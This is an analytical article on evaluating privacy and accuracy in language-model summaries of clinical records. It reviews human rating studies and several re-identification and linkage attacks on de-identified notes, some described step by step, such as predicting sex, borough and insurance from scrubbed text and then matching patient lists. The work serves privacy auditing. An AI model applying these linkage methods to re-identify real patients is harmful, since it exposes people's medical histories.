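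When de-identification software removes a word by mistake, the model can fill the gap with a false diagnosis, and a reader can't tell from the summary alone. This is a reason to summarize the original record first and remove identifiers afterward, at least where the software often deletes medical terms. A hospital that has to start from a de-identified record should tell the model not to fill in gaps, and then check the summary against the original.

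### Facts to compare between the record and the summary

The reviewer should list the important facts from the record before reading the summary, because a fluent summary makes it easy to overlook what is missing. The reviewer can then mark each fact as kept, deliberately blurred, missing or changed. In *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) score errors by how often they occur, how severe they are and how hard they are to detect, using 14 types of failure that they tested on 36 discharge summaries. A reviewer with little time should start with errors that are both severe and hard to notice.

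- **Diagnosis:** Does the summary give the same disease, severity and degree of certainty? Has the model added a cause that the record does not state?
- **Negations:** Are "no", "not" and "stop" still there? Does the summary keep the normal findings that ruled something out?
- **Medicines:** Are the name, dose and frequency right, and is it clear what the patient should start, stop or continue? In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* (2026), models reported some drugs as given when a doctor had only considered them or had them ready.
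- **Allergies:** Does the summary list them, along with any drugs the patient must avoid?
- **Symptoms and examination:** Are the main symptoms and abnormal findings present? Findings from the physical examination were the most common omission in the emergency department study.
- **Tests and scans:** Do the results match, including the units and whether each result was normal?
- **Treatment:** Does the summary include procedures, complications and advice from specialists?
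- **Timing:** Are events in the right order, and do the intervals match the original dates? In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* (2026), 14 of the 17 lowest ratings for correctness involved apparent errors in dating the days after surgery.
- **History:** Does the summary keep earlier illnesses, operations and family or social facts that affect treatment?
- **Follow-up:** Are the appointments, pending tests and warning signs all in the record? GPT-4 invented specialist appointments in the emergency department study.
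- **Gaps:** Has the model filled in anything that de-identification had removed?
- **Blurred details:** Does the vaguer wording still give the medical reason for including the detail?

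## What human raters find when they compare summaries

Hughes and colleagues also had people read some of the summaries, which provides a check on the automatic leak counts and similarity scores. The raters found hardly any leaks and had no clear favorite between the two models. Their answers don't support the trade-off between privacy and usefulness that Hughes and colleagues inferred from them.

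### One hundred pairs of summaries

The researchers drew 100 source documents at random and paired each with two summaries, one by DeepSeek-Chat and one by the fine-tuned Llama-3.3 70B. They considered these the most private frontier model and the best fine-tuned one. Two annotators practiced on ten other pairs, then read all 100 without knowing which model wrote each summary. A third person settled their disagreements.

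| Question | DeepSeek-Chat | Fine-tuned Llama | Both | Neither | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which summary contains identifying details from the source document? | 0 | 5 | 0 | 95 | 0.71 |
| Which contains identifying details that are not in the source document? | 6 | 6 | 1 | 85 | 1.0 |
| Which private summary did you prefer? | 43 | 47 | 10 | 0 | 0.78 |

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

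κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of pairs on which the annotators agreed and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. The correction matters when nearly every answer is the same. If each annotator answered "neither" for 95 pairs and "Llama" for the other five, they would agree on about 90 pairs by chance. A kappa of 0.71 would then mean that they agreed on about 97 pairs and differed on about three. That is good agreement, but the final count included only five leaks, so the third person's decisions on three pairs could have changed the result noticeably.

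The answers to the second question add up to 98, and the paper doesn't explain the missing two. In those answers, raters reported invented identifiers in 13 pairs and real ones in five. An invented age or date can still mislead a doctor or researcher who relies on the summary.

### Did the raters give up privacy for quality?

Hughes and colleagues inferred "an important trade-off" between utility and privacy because Llama leaked more and the raters preferred it. Both differences could be chance. A sign test leaves out ties and calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. That would happen about 6 percent of the time for five leaks against none (*p* = 0.06), and about 75 percent of the time for 47 preferences against 43. The difference in privacy may be real, since one more leak by Llama would have lowered the first figure to 3 percent, but there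 is no evidence of a difference in preference.

A bigger problem is that the raters found no leaks in either summary in 95 of the 100 pairs, so choosing one over the other in those pairs gave up no privacy. Hughes and colleagues don't report which summaries the raters preferred in the other five. If all five votes went to Llama, it would have lost the remaining pairs by 42 to 43.

Raters were not asked to weigh privacy against usefulness. They were asked "Which private summary did you prefer?", so each could judge by whatever mattered to them, such as fluency, length, layout or privacy itself. For instance, two of the DeepSeek-Chat excerpts printed in the paper contain the asterisks that mark bold type, which a reader might dislike for reasons unrelated to medicine.

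The raters probably had no clinical training. The paper describes them only as native English speakers, but it identifies the two people who wrote summaries for another part of the study as medical doctors. A lay reader can tell which summary is easier to follow, but is unlikely to notice that one leaves out a warning about beta blockers. We can therefore learn little from the raters' preferences about utility, if utility means how well a summary serves the next doctor or a researcher.

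### Why people found so few leaks

The automatic detector flagged 47 percent of DeepSeek-Chat's hospital summaries and 21 percent of its refugee summaries, even with the best method for each. The raters found no leaks in 100 of its summaries. Zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, so chance can't explain the gap between the detector's results and the raters'.

The same comparison is harder for the fine-tuned Llama on hospital records, because the paper's table of leaked-documents ratios leaves out that result. The model's true positive rate on those records is 0.01 percent, which doesn't measure how many summaries leaked. On refugee cases, the model's published rates run from 0.65 to 13.16 percent, and five in 100 falls within that range. The paper also doesn't report how many of the 100 documents were hospital records or which prompting method produced the summaries.

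Pronouns are the most likely explanation for the DeepSeek-Chat gap. The detector is instructed to count a single "she" as a leak. The raters' question also listed gender, but a person looking for private information may well overlook a pronoun. The paper's examples suggest some confusion about whether pronouns count. The official count of leaks for DeepSeek-Chat is zero, but the table of leaks "identified by human annotators" includes four from that model. One of those summaries calls the patient "She", and another gives a first name and an age. These examples may have come from the practice pairs, the third person may have overruled an annotator, or an annotator may have marked the words and still answered "neither".

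The form of the question may have contributed, because asking which of two summaries contains a leak draws attention to the differences between them. If both summaries called the patient "he", the correct answer was "both", and the raters never gave that answer. They also had a lot to read, since a hundred source documents of average length come to roughly 200,000 words, not counting the summaries.

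The detector can also wrongly count invented details as leaks, but the raters found invented details in only seven of DeepSeek-Chat's summaries, far too few to explain the gap. Running the detector on the same 200 summaries and having someone examine every disagreement could narrow down the causes, but Hughes and colleagues don't report doing this.

For now, the raters' count is a rough guide to how often these models reveal names, dates and places. The automatic count is probably more accurate under the study's full definition of a leak.

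### Whether a parent's illness is private

One DeepSeek-Chat summary described a retired engineer who lived with a spouse, didn't smoke and drank occasionally. It also listed the mother's urosepsis (a severe infection that starts in the urinary tract) and the father's heart failure. The two annotators disagreed about whether the parents' illnesses were private. One thought they were, because knowing both could make the family easier to identify.

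Both positions are reasonable, because the annotators applied different standards. The question listed dates, gender, names, race and locations, and a father's heart failure is none of these. But the list is meant to stop people from recognizing the patient, and a combination of two parental illnesses, a former occupation and a diagnosis could help someone do that. The paper records no objection to "retired engineer", which a neighbor would probably recognize sooner than the mother's infection.

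Annotators would disagree in the same way about Ruth Calloway's summary. One who followed the list would pass the mention of her brother's fatal wasp sting, while one who realized it could be matched to an obituary would flag it. A high kappa on the listed categories doesn't measure agreement on details like this one.

### Summaries written by two doctors

For a comparison with human writing, Hughes and colleagues gave two medical doctors 74 of the hospital records with invented identities, 37 each. The doctors followed written guidelines to write a private summary of each record, then checked each other's summaries for privacy problems. The table gives the percentage true positive rate, which counts only details that appear in both the record and the summary.

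| Type of detail | Doctors | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Chat | Llama-3.3 70B, not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 4.0 | 8.0 | 16.3 | 26.4 |
| Locations | 0 | 12.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Names | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Dates | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Race | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The doctors leaked only gender, through pronouns. Gender was also the most common leak for DeepSeek-Chat and Llama, which supports the idea that pronouns account for much of the difference between the raters and the detector.

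The paper's text doesn't match this table. The text gives both GPT-4o and Llama a 12 percent leak rate for locations, such as a patient's town, but the table gives Llama 1.0 percent, far below GPT-4o. The text also reports a 4 percent rate for ages, which the table doesn't cover. It describes GPT-4o as prone to leaking names, but the table shows zero for GPT-4o and 2.0 percent for Llama.

The doctors' summaries were also closer to the hospital's originals. They scored 33.95 on ROUGE-1, which measures shared words, while the best model in the comparison scored 31.94. On BERTScore, which compares meanings, they scored 82.44 against 81.86. The doctors' summaries were the most private and had the highest scores, which suggests that hiding names, dates and places doesn't inevitably make a summary worse.

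This evidence against an unavoidable trade-off has three weaknesses. The models' scores are identical to those for the full test set, so they apparently don't come from the same 74 records as the doctors' scores. The comparison also leaves out the fine-tuned models, which beat the doctors' BERTScore in eight of twelve published hospital results. Hospital staff wrote the reference summaries, so doctors may score well partly because they write like other doctors.

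Nobody checked the doctors' summaries for medical errors, and one example in the paper suggests that someone should have. In the record with invented details, a patient who had surgery in 2020 came in with a bowel obstruction in 2023. The accompanying human-written summary mentions "a history of recent surgery". If the summary describes the same record, the doctor hid the date by making a three-year-old operation sound new, when "surgery three years earlier" would have hidden it just as well. That wording could affect how a reader interprets the obstruction.

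The doctors' results therefore suggest that a skilled writer can hide the listed identifiers with little loss of usefulness, but they don't show this for details outside the list, such as Ruth's occupation.

### What 677 people and 13 models considered private

Two annotators who share a list can agree fairly well, but people agree much less without one. For *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025) asked 677 people in 45 countries to rate how private texts were, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). The 250 texts included blog posts, work emails, medical questions, mental health posts and restaurant reviews. Each person rated 20 of them, which gave about 55 ratings per text. Thirteen language models rated all 250 on the same scale.

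The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle many raters who each see only some of the texts. Alpha was low among the people, at 0.39. Among the models it averaged 0.58 but varied widely. The seven commercial models reached 0.84, while the two smallest open-weight models, with a billion parameters each, reached only 0.13.

The participants' explanations show why they disagreed. Some looked for names, places and employers. One wrote, "If you cannot identify the person, I always chose harmless". Others judged the topic and rated anything about mental health as private, or imagined how embarrassed the writer would be. The scale's wording made this disagreement more likely, because its descriptions combine how sensitive a text is with how easily it identifies someone. In a clinical summary, a sentence about depression is sensitive but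 fits millions of people. A detail that isn't sensitive, such as Ruth's beekeeping, could still identify her.

Meisenbacher and colleagues report that models tend to rate texts as more private than people do, with an average of 2.6 against 2.4. Their table shows that this difference comes from the four smallest models, which have 4 billion parameters or fewer. Without them, the models' average falls to about 2.3, slightly below the human one. An exception is mental health blog posts, which people rated 3.2 on average and 12 of the 13 models rated higher, up to 4.5 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

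The models agreed with individual people about as well as two people agreed with each other. They agreed more closely with the average human rating than people did with each other, and the researchers take this as a sign that models can stand in for general opinion. But an average of 55 ratings is much less variable than one person's rating, so a typical participant would also agree better with the average than with another participant. A model could give a hospital a cheap first estimate of how private the public would find a text, but it could not show whether a particular patient would object. None of the texts was a clinical summary.

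### What clinicians and patients think of de-identified text

Few researchers have asked clinicians or patients to judge actual summaries for privacy. In *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026), Xu, Pythoud and colleagues used small open-weight models at a Swiss university hospital to turn 14 discharge letters into notes for patients. Two clinicians rated the notes for clinical accuracy and clarity, and their ratings generally ranged from dissatisfied to neutral. The study could not test how well the models protect privacy, because software had already removed the identifiers from the letters, leaving the models little to leak.

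Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, review two studies of notes in which software had replaced names and other identifiers with realistic substitutes. Clinicians found it nearly impossible to tell which identifiers were real ones that the software had missed, even when the notes were their own.

Clinicians can be good at recognizing a patient from the course of an illness. In a hospital simulation described in *Designing privacy-friendly digital whiteboards for mediation of clinical progress* (2014), a screen showed staff messages without patient names, such as that a patient on the ward had new X-ray images. The staff could usually work out who it was. One nurse explained that she had eight patients and that they never had operations at the same time. This isn't a privacy failure on a ward, where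 staff are supposed to know who the patient is. But a clinician asked to check a summary for release may also recognize the patient from details that no list of identifiers contains, especially in a small hospital.

Physicians also disagree about what de-identified means. *Physician privacy concerns when disclosing patient data for public health purposes* (2011) reports discussions about sharing data during an influenza outbreak. Some physicians would have included postal codes and others would not, and they asked for clear guidelines. Many also thought removing identifiers was not enough and that patients should have a say.

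Patients and the public tend to support the use of medical text for research, with conditions, when researchers consult them. Ford and colleagues describe workshops held alongside a study of a year of discharge summaries from three Edinburgh hospitals. Participants thought that some details, such as the ages of a patient's children, were too specific to share unless the research needed them, but they also worried that removing too much would make the data less useful. Deciding what to include in a private summary requires a similar judgment, because it depends on what each detail is for.

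In *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?* (2020), Ford, Oswald and colleagues gave 18 members of the public three days to consider that question. The participants tried anonymizing a health record, questioned experts, and heard arguments for and against sharing. They favored sharing medical data but were more cautious about doctors' free text than about coded entries, and preferred that a computer extract the information. They didn't compare summaries, so the study can't show how much detail they would have given up for more privacy.

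### How to measure the trade-off

A study of the trade-off should compare versions of the same summary that differ only in how much they hide. For Ruth, one version could remove the listed identifiers but keep "beekeeper" and the brother's death. A second could replace these two details with "outdoor work" and "a severe reaction in a close relative", and a third could omit both. If the model, length and layout stay the same, a difference in the ratings would have to come from the hidden details. The records should include plenty of cases like Ruth's, since pairs of summaries without private details can't reveal a trade-off.

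One group of raters should judge usefulness and another should judge privacy. Clinicians could use each version for a stated task, such as planning follow-up or deciding whether the patient fits a trial, and mark which necessary facts were missing. Each clinician should see only one version of a given patient's summary, because they would remember details from the other. The privacy raters could check each summary against its source document for identifying details, using written rules that cover pronouns, approximate ages, occupations and relatives' illnesses. The researchers could plant known identifiers in some summaries to find out how many the raters miss.

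Only then should anyone choose between versions. The researchers could show patients, clinicians and data managers what each version loses and how much harder it makes identification, and ask which one they would release to a particular recipient. Their choices would supply a number that developers currently make up. Shao, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentStealth*, train a model to hide personal details in social media posts by maximizing

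*J* = λ(1 − *A*) + (1 − λ)*U*

where *A* is the share of personal attributes that an attacking model guesses correctly, *U* is utility on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is the weight on privacy. The developer sets λ. Suppose that raters have no preference between two versions, one of which lowers *A* from 0.3 to 0.1 and also lowers *U* from 0.9 to 0.8. The gain of 0.2λ must then equal the loss of 0.1(1 − λ), so λ is one third. The answer would probably vary with the recipient and the kind of detail, and a formula that treats a revealed name like a revealed age group is too simple for release decisions. Shao and colleagues also measure *U* by similarity to the original text, which a clinical study would have to replace with the clinicians' judgments.

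The study would need more pairs and more raters than Hughes and colleagues had. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 60–40 preference, it would need about 194 pairs without ties. Confirming a preference as slight as 47 to 43 would take nearly 4,000 pairs. Two raters may be too few, because clinicians often disagree about quality. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* (2026), physicians rated German discharge notes without knowing which system had written them, and their agreement was low.

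The researchers should publish the annotators' disagreements, sorted by the kind of detail in dispute, along with the final counts. In the Hughes study, one annotator objected to the mention of the parents' illnesses, but this objection doesn't appear in the table of answers.

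## Testing whether patients can still be identified

Leak counts and human ratings both depend on someone deciding in advance which details to look for. Neither shows how many other people fit the summary's description, which largely determines whether a stranger could work out who the patient is. Studies of de-identification software often don't measure this either. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) measured how well several models remove identifying words, but did not evaluate the remaining risk of re-identification, which also depends on how unusual the rest of the text is.

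A linkage test tries to measure the risk that a patient can be identified from a summary. A researcher plays the attacker, works out what the text reveals about the patient, and compares it with a list of people who might be the patient. The fewer people who match, the higher the risk.

### How ordinary facts add up

Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, show how quickly the list of patients matching a description can shrink. They used records of 133,262 artificial patients from Synthea, a program that generates realistic health data. For 5,000 of these patients, they revealed one fact at a time, in roughly the order a doctor would present a case, and counted how many of the 133,262 still matched. This count is *k*, and when *k* is 1, only one patient matches.

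Adding the patient's age in decades cut the median count from 133,262 to about 13,700. Sex, race, ethnicity and marital status came next, followed by diagnoses and the main medicine. After seven or eight facts, the median was in single digits. By the end of the sequence, after at most 11 facts, 79.9 percent of patients had a *k* below 5 and 64.6 percent were unique. None of the facts is on Safe Harbor's list of specific identifiers.

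When the researchers revealed the rarest facts first, the count for the typical patient fell below 5 after four facts instead of seven. The order did not change the final count, which depends only on which facts are known. Someone reading a summary sees all the facts at once, so the final count is the one that matters for release.

The simulated attacker had an unusually good list, which recorded every fact exactly as it was disclosed. The list was also short, with only 133,262 patients. The United States has about 2,500 times as many people, so a patient who is unique on the list may share the same facts with many others elsewhere. Being unique on the list identifies a patient only if the attacker knows that the patient is on it.

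Ruth Calloway's released summary describes an adult in late middle age with systemic mastocytosis who works outdoors and nearly died of an insect sting. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, the country has about 34,000 such patients, and hundreds of them might fit the rest of the description. At the same rate, a hospital with 170,000 patients would have about 17, and perhaps only Ruth would fit. Researchers who get the summary from the hospital know the patient was treated there, so any of them who can also get the hospital's patient list would have to search only about 17 patients with the disease instead of 34,000.

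### Guessing what the software removed

An attacker can also use facts that are no longer in the text, if a language model can infer them from what remains. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested this on 222,949 notes about 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a large hospital system in New York. They removed the identifiers with Philter, a standard rule-based program, and then carried out an attack in four steps:

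1. They fine-tuned BERT, the small 2018 model, on scrubbed notes from 80 percent of the patients. It learned to predict six attributes: sex, borough, whether the patient's ZIP code was richer or poorer than the median, public or private insurance, and the year and month of the note.
2. They had it predict the same attributes for about 17,000 patients whose notes it had not seen.
3. They looked up which people on a patient list had the predicted attributes.
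4. They assumed that the attacker would pick one of those people at random.

The model predicted sex correctly more than 99.7 percent of the time. It beat guessing on all six attributes, even the month, and did so after training on only 1,000 notes. For the borough, Jiang and colleagues also varied how much the model could read:

| What the model read | AUC for predicting the borough |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing) | 50.00 |
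| Diagnosis only | 58.57 |
| Scrubbed note | 78.35 |
| Original note, with identifiers | 82.78 |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks cases. For Brooklyn, for example, it is the chance that the model gives a higher Brooklyn score to a random patient from Brooklyn than to a random patient from elsewhere. A perfect model scores 100. A patient's diagnosis is some evidence of their borough because age, income and illness all vary across the city.

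The model predicted a patient's borough almost as well from the scrubbed notes as from the originals. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of re-identification risk comes from content that people consider safe to share. The table doesn't support such a broad claim, because predicting a borough is only a small part of identifying someone. An original note may contain the patient's name, which identifies her directly but is little help in predicting where she lives. An AUC of 82.78 is also surprisingly low for notes that can contain an address. Probably either many of them don't contain one, or the model failed to use it.

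Some of the 78.35 may not come from medical content either. Philter could have missed the name of a local clinic, and the hospital system has three locations whose doctors may use different templates. The result for diagnosis alone is the clearest evidence that medical facts reveal where a patient lives, but the signal is weak.

### From group size to individual risk

The chance of picking out the right patient is

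*P*(patient identified) = *P*(patient is in the matching group) × 1/*n*

where *n* is the number of people in the group. The six attributes have 2 × 6 × 2 × 2 × 10 × 12 = 5,760 possible combinations. If 170,283 patients were spread evenly over them, about 30 would share each combination. Suppose the model gets all six attributes right for one patient in ten. The attacker would then succeed in 10% × 1/30, or 0.33 percent of cases.

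The attacker can also hedge, for instance by accepting the model's two most likely boroughs and three most likely years. The right patient is then more likely to be in the group, but the group is six times as large. The numbers in this table are invented, except for the size of the full list:

| Attacker's choice | Patient is in the group | People in the group | Patient identified |
|---|---|---|---|
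| Best guess for every attribute | 10% | 30 | 0.33% |
| Two boroughs and three years | 25% | 180 | 0.14% |
| Everyone on the list | 100% | 170,283 | 0.0006% |

Jiang and colleagues tried every such combination of choices. The highest risk was 0.34 percent, or about one patient in 294. An attacker who always guessed the most common values, without reading the scrubbed notes, succeeded at most 0.0091 percent of the time, or one in 11,000. Reading the notes therefore made the attack about 37 times as successful.

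The 0.34 percent is an average, and the risk for an individual patient can be much higher or lower. If the model predicts a patient's attributes correctly and one other person shares them, the patient has a 50 percent chance of being picked. If the model gets the borough wrong, the chance is zero. Jiang and colleagues rightly worry about patients with rare medical histories, but they don't report the risk for those patients separately.

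They also apply the 0.34 percent to larger populations, estimating about 170 identifiable patients in MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records, and more than 800,000 among the 278 million Americans who live in cities. The second calculation gives about 945,000. But each patient's risk depends on the length of the list. If the list doubles and the mix of people stays the same, every group doubles too, so each patient's risk is halved and the expected number of correct picks doesn't change. To identify 800,000 people, an attacker would need a separate patient list for each hospital and would have to know which hospital each note came from.

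### What makes the 0.34 percent too high or too low

One assumption that favors the attacker is that they can train a model on the hospital's own notes, labeled with the true attributes. A dishonest employee or someone who has bought stolen records might have those notes, but most recipients of released text would not. The study didn't test whether a model trained on another hospital's notes would work.

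The second is a complete list of patients that includes all six attributes. Jiang and colleagues mention voter registers as a possible source, but these don't show who has private insurance or in which month a doctor wrote a note. They use the date of the note as a stand-in for the date of birth, although the two are largely unrelated. In practice the attacker would need something close to the hospital's own visit records.

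Other assumptions make the attack weaker than a real one. The simulated attacker narrows the list by six attributes and then picks at random, ignoring the rest of the note. Anyone with the hospital's visit records would probably also have the diagnoses. If 30 people share the six attributes and the patient's disease affects one patient in 100, she is probably the only one of the 30 who has it. The note may also state her age. An attacker could then search for the remaining candidates in newspapers and on social media.

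BERT is also very small by current standards. Jiang and colleagues call their estimate of 0.34 percent a conservative lower bound. That is fair for a well-equipped insider, but the estimate may be far too high for an outsider who has neither the training notes nor the list.

### Evidence that pseudonymization works

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), who measured detection, usefulness and re-identification on the same documents, including 400 German discharge letters, in *The Text Beside the Image*. They ran 13 programs for finding identifiers, among them rule-based software and several language models, and replaced every word that at least one program flagged. They replaced names with realistic invented ones, always using the same substitute for the same real name.

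Two of their attacks tried to undo the replacement. In the first, the attacker matched the frequencies of the invented names with a public list of real ones, because a common surname stays common after replacement. This identified nobody. The only names the attacker got right were ones that the detectors had missed and that had therefore not been replaced.

In the second, the attacker builds a profile of the words that usually surround a person in some documents and looks for a similar profile in others. The researchers also ran this attack on 58,636 e-mails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, where the same people appear again and again:

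| | Discharge letters | Enron e-mails |
|---|---|---|
| Name words found | 99.98% | 99.06% |
| Non-identifying words left alone | 86.86% | 62.35% |
| Right person ranked first, original text | 2.73% | 71.98% |
| Right person ranked first after replacement, untrained attacker | 0% | 0.93% |
| Right person ranked first after replacement, trained attacker | 0.71% | 3.94% |
| Chance | 0.48% | 0.03% |

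One of 2,800 mentions of a person's name remained in the letters. Maier (2026), in an article also called *The Text Beside the Image*, concludes that pseudonymizing clinical text with enough detectors "has become very safe".

The detection result is impressive, but the linkage result for the letters is weak evidence of safety. The attack hardly worked even on the original letters, so the protection had little to prevent. The 0.71 percent corresponds to about one correct match in 138 attempts. More than half of the people appear in only one letter, so the attacker has no other letter to compare it with. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the near-zero figures "describe the corpus more than the protection". The names also weren't real, because the researchers had inserted them into letters that someone else had already de-identified.

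The e-mails are a better test of the method, because the attack was very successful before the researchers replaced the names and mostly failed afterward. When they replaced a word only if two detectors agreed on it, the share of name words found fell from 99.06 to 83.10 percent. The number of names left visible rose from 152 to 1,816, and the untrained attacker's success rose to 5.09 percent. Maier concludes that hospitals should work on finding more identifiers before they work on more sophisticated replacements.

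None of these attacks tests whether someone could recognize a patient from the illness, as a neighbor of Ruth's might. The released letters also keep all their dates, which the researchers describe as a way to re-identify patients. Maier and colleagues have good evidence that an attacker can't easily recover names that the software replaced, but Jiang and colleagues show that text without names still reveals something about who the patient is. A hospital with excellent detectors would still have to deal with that remaining information.

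The 13 detectors also damaged the text, replacing about 13 percent of the words that weren't identifiers, or nearly 300 words in an average letter. Even so, 9.5 percent of the letters contained a remaining identifier, usually something other than a name.

Ford and colleagues reviewed the evidence on clinical text and judged the risk of re-identification "very low" when de-identified text stays in a secure data environment, where approved researchers work under supervision. That judgment depends partly on the environment's controls, so it doesn't apply to a summary on a public website. They also describe how a patient could be re-identified from a one-off fact, such as living on the 14th floor of a public housing block with a broken elevator. An intruder would have to know such a fact already or be able to find it elsewhere, and could use it against only one patient at a time.

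### Identifiers that people missed too

Maier and colleagues knew where every inserted name was, but in real notes people have to mark the identifiers, and they can miss some. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in 100 notes on children with cancer at Texas Children's Hospital. Language models then removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked.

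An expert reviewed 49 of these items and confirmed that all were identifying. Many were local terms, such as "TCH" for the hospital, the names of its buildings, and codes for operating rooms. The researchers then marked the confirmed terms wherever they occurred in the ten notes with the most disagreement, which added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. With the corrected answers, the measured recall of the best model under a standard instruction fell from 97.2 to 84.7 percent on those ten notes, although its output was no worse. The drop would be smaller in an average note, because the researchers chose these ten for their high disagreement.

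An attacker who sees "TCH" can narrow the search from a whole country to one hospital's patients, as in Ruth's case, although "TCH" alone doesn't identify a child. The hospital is also part of what Jiang and colleagues assumed their attacker would know.

The same paper cites a real case in which this was enough. Washington State released hospital discharge data without names or addresses, but with the hospital, the diagnosis and the attending physician. Latanya Sweeney, a privacy researcher, compared the records with news reports that named patients, and matched 35 of 81 people to a single record each. People whose hospital stays are reported in the newspapers, as Ruth's brother's death was, are easier to find than most, but Sweeney needed neither a language model nor a stolen patient list.

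### The 9 percent result from 2024

In the best-known earlier test, *DIRI* (De-Identification/Re-Identification), Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models together, one to read scrubbed notes and the other to read patient profiles, so that each note and its patient's profile would have similar numerical representations. The attacker then chose the profile whose representation was closest to the note's. Even after ClinicalBERT had masked more than 20 percent of the text, the attack picked the right patient for 9 percent of notes, from a database of several thousand people with heart failure.

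The 9 percent is much higher than the 0.34 percent in the New York study, but it comes from notes that were unusually rich in identifiers. When the researchers took each patient's first note, the attack was right only 5 percent of the time, apparently before any masking. They then chose notes whose opening lines contained as many details from the patient profile as possible, such as the record number, address and date of birth. With these notes and a longer input, accuracy before masking rose to about 90 percent. The attacker had also trained on other notes from the same hospital that the same software had masked.

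Morris and colleagues found that about half of the correct matches in heavily masked notes came from indirect identifiers. They matched one patient because nobody else in the database had the same age, sex and city, and better detection of names would not have prevented that match.

### What carries over to summaries

All of these tests used full notes or letters. A summary is shorter, which should make patients harder to identify, but perhaps by less than one would expect. BERT accepts only 512 tokens at a time, and Jiang and colleagues don't mention splitting longer notes, so their model probably processed no more than the first few hundred words of each note, about the length of a discharge summary.

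The details a summary leaves out may matter more than its length. A model that writes in its own words keeps the diagnosis but drops the letterhead, the hospital's template and the doctor's habits of phrasing, all of which could help an attacker guess where the patient was treated. The score for predicting the borough from a good private summary might fall between the 58.57 for diagnosis alone and the 78.35 for a scrubbed note, though nobody appears to have measured this.

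Rewording also makes it harder to match a text with its source. Lison and Anderson (2025), in *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*, describe an attacker who copies phrases from a de-identified document and searches for them in the original collection. Summaries that copy whole sentences are easy to trace this way. But a laboratory value such as Ruth's tryptase of 38 stays the same after rewording and may appear in only one record. The attack requires access to the original records, so it is mainly a concern when the recipient works at the hospital or already holds other data from it.

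No published study appears to have run a linkage test on clinical summaries written for release. The closest is by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivMeSA*, who tested short messages about emergency patients. In their setup, a small model inside the hospital handles the case and asks a stronger outside model for advice. The researchers had another language model extract the clinical facts from each message, such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, and counted the matches among 205,504 emergency patients. The table shows how often ten or fewer patients matched:

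| How the local model protects privacy | Local model | One visit | All of a patient's visits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | Gemma 4 12B | 48% | 92% |
| Instructions only | Granite 4.2 8B | 74% | 99% |
| Rewriting each message | Gemma 4 12B | 1% | 8% |
| Rewriting each message | Granite 4.2 8B | 42% | 91% |
| Training with a penalty for identifiable messages | Either | 0% | 0% |

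Instructing the model to leave out registration details, give age ranges instead of ages, and describe vital signs in words did not protect privacy enough. In one case, an 81-year-old woman was short of breath, and the message written under instructions alone matched only two patients. The trained model's message called her an older adult and matched 22,799 patients. The trained model was also slightly more accurate in its clinical predictions than the model that had only instructions, so the extra privacy didn't reduce usefulness in this task.

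These percentages probably overstate the danger from an outsider, who is unlikely to have a list of names with vital signs. The outside model also repeatedly requested more details, including the patient's job and home, and a summary's reader can't do that. But the match counts don't include occupations, employers and relatives, which the researchers scored separately, so Ruth's beekeeping would not have reduced her count. The zeros come from 100 test patients, so the true share for the trained model could be as high as about 3 percent.

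The last column of the table is the most relevant for a hospital that releases many summaries. Combining several summaries of the same patient may reduce the number of people who fit the facts from thousands to a few. The risk is highest if the hospital gives each patient a permanent code, because the recipient can use it to see which summaries belong together.

Human judges can assess whether an insider might recognize a patient, which counting matches against a list does not measure. In *Anonpsy* (2026), psychiatrists rated rewritten case histories on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant that a knowledgeable insider could plausibly link the text to a particular person. Ordinary rewrites by a language model had a median score of 3. These ratings are opinions about risk, since nobody tried to identify the patients.

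### Testing a hospital's own summaries

A hospital can run a better linkage test than most outsiders because it has the complete patient list. It can have a current model extract every fact from a summary, infer what it can about missing facts, and count how many patients in the hospital's records match. The hospital should test each patient's summaries both separately and together. The smallest counts matter more than the average because they show which patients need more protection.

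The result depends heavily on what the hospital assumes the attacker knows. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) shows this with 1,268 court cases. For a typical document, the method could not rule out any of the 1,268 when the attacker had only basic information about each case, but only one candidate remained when the attacker had keywords from each case, even though the released text was the same.

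Huang and colleagues' method is useful when an attack ranks possible patients instead of producing exact matches. The hospital first runs the attack on a few hundred summaries whose patients it knows and finds the cut-off that keeps the right patient among the remaining candidates 95 percent of the time. It then applies that cut-off to new summaries and counts the candidates left for each one. Huang and colleagues use clinical summaries as their example but did not test the method on any.

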